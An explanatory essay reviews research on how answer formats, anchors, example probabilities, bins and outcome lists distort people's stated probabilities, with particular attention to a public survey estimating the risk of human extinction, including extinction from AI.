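Bruine de Bruin and Carman saw no systematic differences in the means between the formats. In their supplementary figures, however, the plain line gave a higher mean than the blank on all 11 questions where the blank's mean was below 32%, and a lower mean on all five where the blank's was 48% or more. The gaps were under five percentage points. Boundary error would produce this pattern if people are a little less exact when they click on a line than when they type a number.

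Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested validity by comparing people's answers with their age and with whether they later got a flu shot. The judged chance of dying within ten years rose with age, as it should, with correlations of 0.43 for the blank, 0.49 for the plain line and 0.47 for the magnifier. People who thought they were likely to catch flu without a shot should also be more likely to get one. The correlations between that judged chance and getting a shot over the next four months were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.31, in the same order, after adjusting for how likely people thought flu was with a shot. Most differences between the formats could have been due to chance, and the rest mostly favoured the lines over the blank. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line, which respondents also rated slightly above the magnifier.

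This advice is sound for questions about flu or heart disease, but it doesn't extend to extreme probabilities. Rounding every answer to a whole number left the correlations unchanged, so the experiment could not have detected any benefit from distinguishing 0.1% from 0.4%.

### The public survey on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in two formats and found a far larger difference between the results. Alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), it surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered some of the tournament's questions in percentages. Bridget Williams and the institute describe these graduates as largely from the UK and the US. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

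These answers looked unremarkable at first. The 5% fell between the median of 6% for the tournament's experts and the median of 1% for its superforecasters, who are people selected for their outstanding record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled in an interview that he had wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists at all (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

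The institute then asked people from the same sample a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in the 1-in-X follow-up | First answer divided by second |
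|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts mix up the rows. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes the results correctly, but then describes a fall from 5% to 1 in 30 million. That compares the percentage answer for extinction from any cause with the 1-in-X answer for AI alone, which doubles the size of the effect. The mistake barely affects the argument, since the fall is close to six orders of magnitude either way.

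The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median AI risk was two fifths of the median total risk in the percentage answers and half of it in the 1-in-X answers. This comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different people, but it suggests that respondents had a fairly stable idea of how large the AI risk is compared with the others and hardly any idea of the absolute level.

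Karger's explanation is that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, Khan said she was an optimist and leaned towards lower risk, then suggested about 15%. She may have picked a number that sounded low on a scale from 0 to 100, or she may have meant 15% literally and thought it optimistic compared with the figures she had heard from other people. The second explanation fits the survey less well, because the same people gave both sets of answers.

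### Separating the format from the examples

The follow-up both changed the answer format and added examples, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. Respondents were also answering the question for the second time. Someone who first answered 5% and then sees a list that includes lightning deaths may conclude that the researchers thought that answer was too high.

The format alone could be expected to affect answers. Schneider and colleagues report that people generally perceive a risk as greater when they read that "1 in 20 people" will experience it than when they read that it has a 5% chance. If "1 in 20" sounds more alarming, a respondent whose feeling of danger is well expressed by "5%" will need a rarer figure, such as 1 in 40, to express the same feeling in the 1-in-X format. This would shift answers in the observed direction, but the finding gives no reason to expect a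 factor of 750,000. It also comes from people reading about risks to individuals, which is a different task from writing down the chance that everybody dies.

titotal also points out that "1 in N" brings to mind events like a one-in-a-million lottery win, while everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100. Either format could pull answers towards its usual range. In the sextuplets question, the magnifier lowered the median a thousandfold, which is about half the fall in the extinction survey, measured in orders of magnitude. This is the best evidence that a format can have a very large effect without a list of comparison events. But a logarithmic scale also displays small numbers, which may influence answers much as examples do.

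The examples could equally have caused most of the difference by acting as anchors, which are numbers that shift people's answers towards them. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to one of the examples, the 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming president.

A 2-by-2 experiment would separate the effects of the two changes. Researchers would randomly divide new respondents into four groups and ask each person only once. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the 1-in-X format, and one group in each pair would see the ten examples. The institute tested only two of these combinations, percentages without examples and 1-in-X with them. The table gives four invented sets of medians for human extinction, all of which fit the institute's results.

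| If this were true | Percentages, no examples | Percentages, ten examples | 1 in X, no examples | 1 in X, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples matter | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Only the format matters | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Both matter equally | 1 in 20 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 15 million |
| Each matters only with the other | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |

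The last row is quite plausible. People may need the examples to learn what a very small probability looks like, and the 1-in-X format to write it down easily. The largest study by Gurmankin and colleagues also had a 2-by-2 design, and the effect of the format again depended on what information people had. However, their participants saw figures for the risks in question, while the institute's respondents saw figures for unrelated events.

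The percentage box would have to accept many decimals, because otherwise people in those groups couldn't answer 1 in 15 million. The researchers would also have to decide how to write the examples. The lightning example would be "1 in 300,000" in one format and "0.00033%" in the other, and people who saw "1 in 300,000" above a percentage box would have to convert between them. To keep the examples identical, the researchers could print both forms for everyone.

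The experiment would not need an enormous sample. Suppose each group had 228 people, a quarter of the original survey's sample, and answers within a group had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Chance would typically shift a group's average on a logarithmic scale by about 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the difference between two groups by about 0.3. An effect of one order of magnitude would be easy to detect, and the total difference to be explained is almost six orders of magnitude. Answers of exactly zero have no logarithm, so the researchers would have to compare medians as well.

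### Why a lower answer may not be a truer one

The 1-in-X answers may not show what people really believed once they had understood small probabilities. The sextuplets question is some evidence that they do, because the format with more room for small numbers gave the better answer. But sextuplets are known to be extremely rare, so almost anything that lowered the answers would have improved them. A format that always pushed people towards tiny numbers would also lower their answers about extinction, whether the true probability was large or small.

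The 1-in-X format can also produce answers that are too low. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting, in the form "1 in X". She guessed lower than one in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she raised her answer to about 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure, which Karger gave as around 1 in 50,000. Her first answer was at least 20 times too low. This is one person and one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples improve answers on average.

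His team also found signs that some of the extinction answers were not estimates. In further work with the public, the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that AI causing extinction was at least as unlikely as anything on the list, which is a sensible opinion. If so, the figure they reported depended on where the list stopped. Someone with that opinion would answer 1 in 10 million if the list ended with a newborn becoming president, but 1 in 300,000 if it ended with lightning.

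But even 1-in-X answers may be too high. Replying to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, Stan Pinsent suggested that people whose true credence is 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the other way round, because they rarely think about anything that unlikely. This is plausible, but only for people who have such a precise credence.

The institute could have learned more by asking the same people a third time, in percentages and without the examples, to see whether they went back to 5%. But that would not show which figure was closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would have to ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, and see which format produced smaller errors. They would still have to assume that a format that works for bee stings also works for an event that has never happened.

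## Experiments with anchors and example numbers

An anchor can pull people's answers towards it even when it is obviously irrelevant to the question. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on, then asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

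Between 1985 and 1987, the psychologist Scott Plous, who describes this experiment in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, used the same design to ask more than 2,000 people for the chances of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some people first said whether the chances were above or below 1%, others did the same for 90% (or 99% in one version), and a third group saw no anchor. Compared with the third group, people gave lower estimates after the low anchor and higher estimates after a high one. Asking about the chance of no war instead of war made no significant difference. People who knew more about nuclear issues, or worried more about them, did not seem any less affected by the anchors.

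### Deaths by electrocution and by car

Survey designers give true examples to help people answer. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested the effect of such examples on 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. They told 34 of them that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year in the United States, and the other 40 that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000. Both figures were roughly correct. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from each of the remaining 40 causes on a list of 41.

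| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate after the electrocution figure | Estimate after the motor accident figure | Second estimate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 88 | 379 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 64 | 128 | 2.0 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 3,691 | 8,441 | 2.3 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 4,737 | 10,668 | 2.3 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 21,503 | 25,900 | 1.2 |

These are geometric means, calculated after Lichtenstein and colleagues dropped four people who gave implausible answers. By their count, the group with the motor accident figure gave the higher estimate for 34 of the 41 causes. For the median cause, its estimate was about twice as high. The anchors differed by a factor of 50, so on a log scale the gap between the estimates was about a fifth of the gap between the anchors. The typical gap was larger, at fourfold, for the eight rarest causes, which killed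 fewer than 20 people a year each and included botulism and polio.

The two groups gave different estimates but ranked the causes in nearly the same order, and the logarithms of their estimates had a correlation of 0.98. The instructions may have contributed to this agreement, because they encouraged people to go back and change answers until the relative sizes looked right.

The experiment had no group without an anchor, so it can't show whether the small figure lowered the estimates, the large one raised them, or both. Some of the change in the estimates was also reasonable, because someone who would have guessed 10,000 motor deaths and learns that the figure is 50,000 has good reason to raise other guesses too.

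But answers were still inaccurate when the example was true, and which example worked better depended on the cause of death. Respondents given the electrocution figure gave better estimates for all eight of the rarest causes, while those given the motor accident figure did better on most causes that kill more than 1,500 people a year. A researcher would have to know roughly how common an event is to choose a helpful example, and nobody knows roughly how likely human extinction is.

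### Answer options as anchors

A list of answer options can act as an anchor even if the question contains no number. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 adults in one experiment and 79 employees in another how much television they watched each day. For some, the lowest option was half an hour or less and the highest was over two and a half hours. For the others, the lowest option covered everything up to two and a half hours and the highest began at four and a half. People given the shorter times reported watching less, and estimated that the average person watched less.

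Yet the people who reported less viewing also rated television as more important in their lives, and in the second experiment they were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people inferred the average from the options and compared themselves with it. An hour and a half is near the middle of the scale with shorter times, so someone who watches two hours looks like a heavy viewer on that scale. A scale of tiny probabilities might likewise lead people to give a lower probability of extinction while feeling that their answer is high.

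*What mediates the impact of response alternatives on frequency reports* describes three experiments in which 372 undergraduates reported on watching television and drinking beer. The response options affected answers more when people remembered fewer specific occasions, and people asked about extinction have no such occasions to remember.

Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found a similar effect on probabilities. They gave 191 young adults, mostly students, short descriptions of 32 psychiatric patients and asked for the probability that each would harm someone within three years. One group chose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The other group's scale had six options at or below 10%, starting at "less than 1 chance in 1,000", and its top option was "greater than 40%".

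The mean probability was 44% on the ordinary scale and 12% on the one with many small values. The order of the patients barely changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' averages. Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment, asking 137 forensic clinicians with a median of 12 years in practice to judge eight of the patients. The means were 41% and 19%, and the correlation was 0.99.

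They suggest that people treated the options as steps on a rating scale and paid little attention to the numbers. Their published counts fit this well for the students, whose average mark was 44% of the way along the ordinary scale and 40% along the scale with small values. The clinicians' average mark was 41% of the way along the ordinary scale and 51% along the small-value scale. The clinicians seem to have chosen higher steps on the small-value scale to make up for its smaller numbers, but not nearly high enough.

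Participants also said whether they would call each patient dangerous. The clinicians called about a third of the patients dangerous on either scale. But of the patients they had given a 20% probability of violence, they called 2% dangerous when using the ordinary scale and 53% when using the one with small values. The scale changed what the clinicians meant by "20%" much more than it changed their opinion of the patients.

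In a later postal survey, 409 of the 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law made similar judgments. Options that distinguished between small probabilities again led to lower answers. This happened even when the psychiatrists judged relative frequencies instead of probabilities, and when they were first taught how to make such judgments.

### How anchors might work

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In one version, they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks African countries make up between 25% and 45% of UN members would stop near 25% when adjusting up from 10%, and near 45% when adjusting down from 65%. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people may stop early because a large adjustment feels extreme.

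Another explanation is selective recall, which Strack and Mussweiler (1997) called selective accessibility. To decide whether the true value is above or below the anchor, people consider whether the anchor might be right. This brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and people still have those facts in mind when they make their own estimate. If this is right, the anchor changes the judgment itself, at least for a while.

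People may also read the number as a hint about what is normal, as they seem to have done with the television options. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) report that respondents assume the ends of a scale mark the extremes of real behaviour. This is a sensible way to read a questionnaire, but it does not explain the wheel-of-fortune result, because people could see that the number was picked at random.

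Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed instead that an anchor changes how people use the numbers, not their belief about the object. They call this scale distortion. For example, 1,000 pounds seems heavier to someone who has just thought about the weight of a raccoon. That person will then give a lower number for the weight of a giraffe, even though their idea of how heavy a giraffe is has not changed.

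To separate this theory from the others, they used anchors unrelated to the object being estimated. People who first estimate a raccoon's weight give a lower figure for a giraffe, although nobody has asked them to compare the giraffe with anything, and a raccoon's weight is no hint about a giraffe's. Selective recall gives no reason to expect this. The effect also usually disappeared when the two estimates were on different scales. If thinking about raccoons had made people believe that giraffes were lighter, they should have given lower answers on any scale of weight.

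Frederick and Mochon (2013), in *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, looked for the limits of the effect. It seems to occur only when the objects are of a similar kind, since estimating a tricycle's weight does not change people's estimates of a giraffe's weight.

The theory implies that an anchor should stop affecting estimates as soon as a person uses the scale for something else. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this on 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, a display like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and people said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Raising the anchor from its lowest value to its highest still raised the estimate by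 about 234 metres. A person's previous estimate, which should have distorted the scale most according to the theory, had a far smaller effect.

This is strong evidence that scale distortion isn't the only cause of anchoring, but it doesn't refute the theory. People might have remembered the anchor, or a rough size they settled on during the comparison. Bahník accepts that scale distortion explains the raccoon effect better than rival theories do, but points to experiments by Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) in which an anchor carried over to a different scale. Several processes probably produce the same kind of error.

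People's choices give some evidence on whether anchors change their beliefs. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) mailed a description of a patient with a possible blood clot in the lung to family doctors in Iowa, 191 of whom replied. Each doctor said whether the chance of a clot was above or below an anchor of either 1% or 90%, then estimated the chance and chose a treatment. The mean estimate was 23% after the 1% anchor and 53% after the 90% anchor, but the two groups' treatment choices did not differ.

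Doctors who gave higher estimates tended to treat more aggressively, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation between the anchor and the estimate was 0.51. If the anchor had changed the doctors' beliefs, and those beliefs had guided treatment, the correlation between the anchor and treatment should have been about 0.51 × 0.33, or 0.17. It was −0.01, which favours scale distortion or something like it. However, doctors may choose a treatment directly from the symptoms, in which case their choice is weak evidence of how the anchor affected their beliefs.

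### What a lightning example would do to an extinction estimate

Suppose a person who would otherwise put the probability of human extinction at 5% first reads that 1 person in 300,000 dies by lightning. All four explanations predict a lower answer, but their other predictions differ.

| Explanation | Why the answer falls | How a researcher could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The person moves up from 1 in 300,000 and stops at the first plausible figure | A high example should raise the answer just as easily |
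| Selective recall | The person considers whether extinction could be that rare and thinks of reasons why humanity would survive | The person should also sound less worried when answering in words |
| Hint | The person concludes that the researcher expects tiny answers | The effect should vanish if the person knows that a computer chose the example at random |
| Scale distortion | After 1 in 300,000, a probability of 5% looks enormous | An answer in words should stay the same, and so should a percentage if the example is in the 1-in-X format |

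Only selective recall requires a change in the person's belief about extinction, and it fits a plain list of examples least well, because people given the list aren't asked to compare extinction with lightning. Scale distortion also fits poorly if death by lightning is as different from human extinction as a tricycle is from a giraffe. The hint explanation doesn't depend on a comparison or on similarity between the two events.

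Lichtenstein and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Suppose an anchor moves an answer a fixed share of the way towards itself in log-odds, as the prior does in the shrinkage model. In their data this share was about 0.19 for the median cause of death and 0.36 for the eight rarest. After reading the lightning example, a person who would have said 1 in 20 would answer about 1 in 120 with the smaller share and 1 in 640 with the larger. Even an example of 1 in 10 million would lower the answer only to about 1 in 2,300 with the larger share.

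That is a big change, but it is far too small to account for the median of 1 in 15 million in the public survey that listed such examples. Anchoring of this strength could explain about two of the nearly six orders of magnitude. The rest would have to come from the 1-in-X format, from people learning what small probabilities mean, or from anchors having a much stronger effect when people have no relevant memories to draw on. The last is quite possible, since even death by polio is more familiar than extinction.

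### Expertise, warnings and rewards

The Iowa doctors were judging a condition from their own field, and the anchors still moved their mean estimate by 30 percentage points. Plous describes an experiment by Northcraft and Neale (1987) that found a similar effect among estate agents. The agents toured a house in Tucson and received ten pages of information about it, identical except for the listing price. On average, they appraised the house at $114,204 when the listing price was $119,900 and at $128,754 when it was $149,900. Only about one agent in ten mentioned the listing price among the three things that had mattered most. This is weaker evidence of error than the doctors' answers, because a listing price carries some information about a house.

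*What have I just done?* describes the research on whether knowledge reduces anchoring as mixed. In one study it cites, people who knew more about German cars were just as susceptible to anchors when estimating car prices. General expertise may matter less than having already settled on a number. An AI researcher who decided years ago that the risk is 10% can repeat that figure whatever examples the survey gives. A colleague who knows as much about AI but has never estimated the risk has to come up with a number during the survey, so the examples may influence the answer more.

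Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to help much. Brewer and colleagues recount experiments by Wilson and others in which people were told that the anchor would bias their answer, and even in which direction, but the effect remained. A $50 prize for the most accurate participant didn't remove it either. Brewer and colleagues also told some of the doctors in their own study that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and might contact them with questions, but this made no difference to the anchoring. Another review, *Anchoring effect*, concludes that people's estimates usually move towards the anchor even when they try to resist it.

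Rewards may be an exception. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) suggest that paying for accuracy makes people adjust further from an anchor when they know which direction to adjust. Someone who reads that an adult giraffe weighs more than 50 pounds knows to adjust upward, and a reward may persuade them to adjust further. A survey about extinction can't reward accuracy, and respondents who try to correct for an example of 1 in 300,000 don't know whether it has moved their estimates away from the truth or towards it.

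## Experiments with probability bins and lists of outcomes

Some surveys ask respondents to tick one of several ranges, or bins, such as "0–5%" or "40–60%". Others ask them to divide 100% among a list of outcomes that covers every possibility, as AI Impacts does with five outcomes in its survey of AI researchers. The bin they tick doesn't show where in the range their credence lies. A list of outcomes lets people give exact numbers, but the probability they give to one outcome depends on how many others are listed.

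### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained part of this with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, by weighing how much evidence for each description comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) is the support for its alternative B, then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The probabilities of A and B always add up to 100%. But when people judge each part of a broad description separately, the parts usually have more support in total than the broad description does. Psychologists call this subadditivity.

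For example, suppose someone's support is 99 for "humanity survives this century" and 1 for "humanity goes extinct", so they put extinction at 1%. A researcher then splits the extinction entry into three, for AI, a pandemic and any other cause. If each has a support of 0.8, the total probability of extinction rises to 2.4 / (99 + 2.4), or about 2.4%, although the person has learned nothing new.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had already found a related effect when they asked novices and experts why a car might fail to start. Craig Fox, David Bardolet and Daniel Lieb describe the experiment in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005). People divided the probability among named causes, such as a dead battery, and a final entry for all other causes. When the researchers removed some named causes from the list, all of the probability assigned to those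 causes should have moved to "all other causes". Only part of it did, and the rest went to the remaining named causes.

Most researchers concluded that people overlook whatever a list leaves out. Fox and Robert Clemen tested this with a question about which business school would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Some people judged the probability that it would be a school other than Wharton. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in that question did not raise their answers, but giving each school its own line and adding up the answers produced a higher total. People who follow business schools are unlikely to forget Harvard, so the number of lines itself seems to matter.

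### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving each of the n listed outcomes a probability of 1/n, which they call the ignorance prior, then adjust too little for what they know. Partition dependence is the resulting bias towards 1/n.

A question's wording can affect answers by suggesting a list of outcomes, even if no list is shown. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. This wording suggests two outcomes, so the equal share is 50%. They asked others for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes and an equal share of 14%. The median answers were 30% and 15%, although the two questions mean the same thing.

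In another of their experiments, the event covered five of the seven days. If all outcomes were equally likely, its probability would be 71% under the wording that suggested seven outcomes and 50% under the wording that suggested two. The seven-outcome wording also produced the higher mean answer, 72% against 61%. This rules out the idea that mentioning a whole class of outcomes simply makes people give lower numbers.

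These experiments had only 20 to 53 people in each group. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of them with 603 Americans. The effect reappeared for questions about weather, sport and a job application, but it was mostly weaker. It did not replicate for the question with the smallest equal share, which was about the probability that IBM's share price would rise more that day than any other in the Dow Jones index of 30 companies. The median answer was 10% with the two-outcome wording and 5% with the other, but the difference could have been due to chance.

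Ding and Feldman also asked everyone for the chance that each event would not happen, which may have led people in both groups to think in terms of two outcomes by the later questions. Among those who answered the IBM question first, the mean answer was 22% with the two-outcome wording and 14% with the 30-outcome wording. The wording made no clear difference among everyone else. Ding and Feldman still judged the effect of question order to be very small.

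Fox and Rottenstreich had also offered people a bet on a share price instead of asking for a number. With the two-outcome wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the other wording, which suggests that the wording changed people's beliefs. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. But the replication's bet was also about IBM, and the wording had no clear effect on people's stated probabilities for IBM either, so the replication can't show whether partition dependence affects beliefs or only the numbers people write down.

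### Trained respondents

Fox and Clemen gave a question of this kind to members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision analysis, which often involves obtaining probabilities from experts. They asked how many members the society would have in five years. Half the respondents saw five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000". The other half saw one range for 1,000 or fewer and four ranges above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second, where it was the total for the four upper ranges.

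The members may have taken the ranges as a hint about the society's size, as people did with the television options. An experiment with MBA students who had studied probability theory makes this explanation less likely. The students judged where two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and Jakarta's JSX, would end the year, using a different set of ranges for each. One set had three ranges for values up to 4,000 and one for higher values, and the other did the reverse. Each student used the last digit of their telephone number to match the sets to the indexes, so the ranges could not be a hint about either index.

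The typical student knew nothing about the Jakarta stock index. The median probability of it closing at or below 4,000 was 25% when that outcome was one range and 75% when it was split into three, exactly the result of assigning every range the same probability. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, the medians were 25% and 50%, so knowledge reduced the effect but left a large inconsistency.

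*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a model of how people judge probabilities, gives a reason why knowledge helps. It assumes people imagine cases and combine them with a prior belief that all the outcomes are equally likely. The fewer cases they can imagine, the more the prior affects their answer. Suppose the prior is worth one imagined case for each of five outcomes. Someone who imagines 20 cases, none ending in extinction, would answer 1/25, or 4%, while someone who imagines 200 such cases would answer 1/205, or about 0.5%.

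Betting real money does not seem to remove the bias. Caltech describes a study by Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues that covered 6.3 million starts in horse races from 1992 to 2001. Bettors overrated long shots in races with fewer horses, where an equal split gives each horse a larger probability. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports partition dependence even when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

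### How strong the pull is

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model an answer as a mixture of the person's own view and an equal share. In its simplest form,

reported value = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p,

where p is the person's credence and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the equal share. With w = 0.2, a person who believes 0.1% reports about 4.1% on a list of five outcomes and about 10.1% on a list of two. If the person believes 1 in 15 million, the figures are 4.0% and 10.0%. The formula therefore sets a minimum answer of w/n, however small the belief.

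A researcher can estimate w by asking two groups the same question but giving them different lists. If both groups hold the same beliefs on average, w is the gap between their answers divided by the gap between the equal shares. For the Decision Analysis Society, this is (27 − 12) / (80 − 20), or 0.25. The values of w in the table are rough because they come from applying the same calculation to the other published averages.

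| Question and respondents | Equal shares | Average answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday the hottest day, students | 50% and 14% | 30% and 15% | 0.42 |
| Sunday the hottest day, replication | 50% and 14% | 32% and 27% | 0.15 |
| Job application, replication | 50% and 10% | 60% and 48% | 0.31 |
| IBM shares, replication | 50% and 3% | 20% and 18% | 0.04 |
| Society membership, decision analysts | 80% and 20% | 27% and 12% | 0.25 |
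| NASDAQ, MBA students | 75% and 25% | 50% and 25% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index, MBA students | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 1.00 |

The replication rows use means and the others use medians. A value of 0.2 is plausible, but so is almost any other value, and there is no published estimate for AI researchers judging extinction. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) fitted a more elaborate version of the formula, which also included the influence of people's earlier answers, to two sets of experts' answers. The biases persisted even with careful questionnaire design, and their size depended on the order of the questions and on whether the questions were on the same page.

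The shape of the formula is as uncertain as the size of w. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes that people raise each probability to a power λ and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this shrinks an answer towards 50% in log-odds. The linear formula with w = 0.2 and the power formula with λ = 0.8 then both turn a belief of 30% into an answer of about 34%. For a belief of 0.1%, the linear formula gives 10.1% and the power formula gives 0.4%. People in the table's experiments thought the events were far more likely than 0.1%, so the results can't show which formula is right near zero.

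A mixture of people who answer differently could produce the same mean, as with noisy memory. If one person in five writes the equal share and everyone else accurately reports a belief of 0.1%, the mean on a five-outcome list is again 4.1%, but the median is 0.1%. Such a mixture is realistic, because 49% of the answers to questions that suggested many outcomes in Fox and Rottenstreich's first experiment were exactly the equal share. It also helps explain why some people answer 0%, which the formula rules out for anyone with w above zero.

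### When a longer list lowers the total

Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) found an effect in the opposite direction, which they called the unlikelihood effect. In one of their 13 experiments, everyone read that a person has a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some people then read how much of this risk came from each of seven kinds of flea, with figures such as 8% and 10%. These people rated the infection as less likely than did people who read only about a single kind of flea. Karmarkar and Kupor suggested that the small numbers made people think of the infection as unlikely.

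In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the data and found that a small group with extremely low answers produced much of the effect in most of the experiments. Most people who saw the seven figures still answered near 58%. Ingendahl and colleagues then ran six preregistered experiments. The table gives the effect size in standard deviations, where zero means the list made no difference.

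| Experiment | What people judged | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flea infection, followed by an explanation of the answer | 0.10 among people who mentioned the 58%, 1.17 among those who did not |
| 2a | Flea infection | 0.70 |
| 2b | Flea infection, with a pie chart | 0.23 |
| 2c | Flea infection, after solving a similar addition problem | 0.00 |
| 3 | Harm from a lack of vitamin B12, with 21 routes adding up to 96% | 1.39 without a pie chart, 0.87 with one |
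| 4 | An allergic inflammation, with two routes of 46% and 40% | 0.85 without an addition problem, 0.37 with one |

Participants' explanations in the first experiment show that some averaged the seven figures, which gives about 8%, when they should have added them. Others considered factors outside the scenario, such as unreported infections. Of the 192 participants, 47 had not understood how to solve the task, according to at least one of two coders, and the effect was much larger in this group.

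Misreading explains the vitamin experiment less well. People who saw the 21 routes never saw the total, and only eight of them later gave the correct sum of 96%. Hardly anyone adds 21 numbers in their head, so they seem more likely to have guessed roughly than to have misunderstood the question. The effect in the fourth experiment also remained after people practised addition. Ingendahl and colleagues accept that small numbers may have some further influence, perhaps by changing what people regard as "extremely likely" on the slider.

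The unlikelihood effect is compatible with partition dependence because the tasks differ. In the flea experiments, respondents judged a total from small numbers the researchers supplied, whereas in the business school experiment, respondents supplied the numbers and the researchers added them. Both effects could occur in one survey. Suppose a respondent assigns probabilities of 2%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 1% to five causes of extinction, which the researcher adds to get 7%. If the survey then asks for the total risk, a respondent who averages the five figures will answer 1.4%.

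### What a wide lowest bin hides

If a survey's lowest bin is "under 5%", a person who thinks the probability is 4% and a person who thinks it is 1 in 15 million tick the same box. When more than half the respondents tick it, the median could be anywhere from zero to 5%. Analysts often replace a bin with its midpoint, which here is 2.5%. That is 25 times too high for someone whose estimate is 0.1%, and 375,000 times too high for someone whose estimate is 1 in 15 million.

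The loss matters only if people can tell small probabilities apart. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about 380 questions in world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a bin and measured how much accuracy fell, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better.

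| Forecasts rounded into | Increase in Brier score, all forecasters: mean (median) | Increase in Brier score, superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3 bins | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| 7 official US intelligence bins, narrower at the ends | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6% (1.7%) |

The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small increase is a large proportion. Even so, rounding clearly discarded some of their knowledge. The last two rows both have seven bins, but the official scale's end bins are about five percentage points wide instead of fourteen, and rounding to that scale worsened superforecasters' scores far less. For questions with extreme answers, the width of the end bins can matter more than the number of bins.

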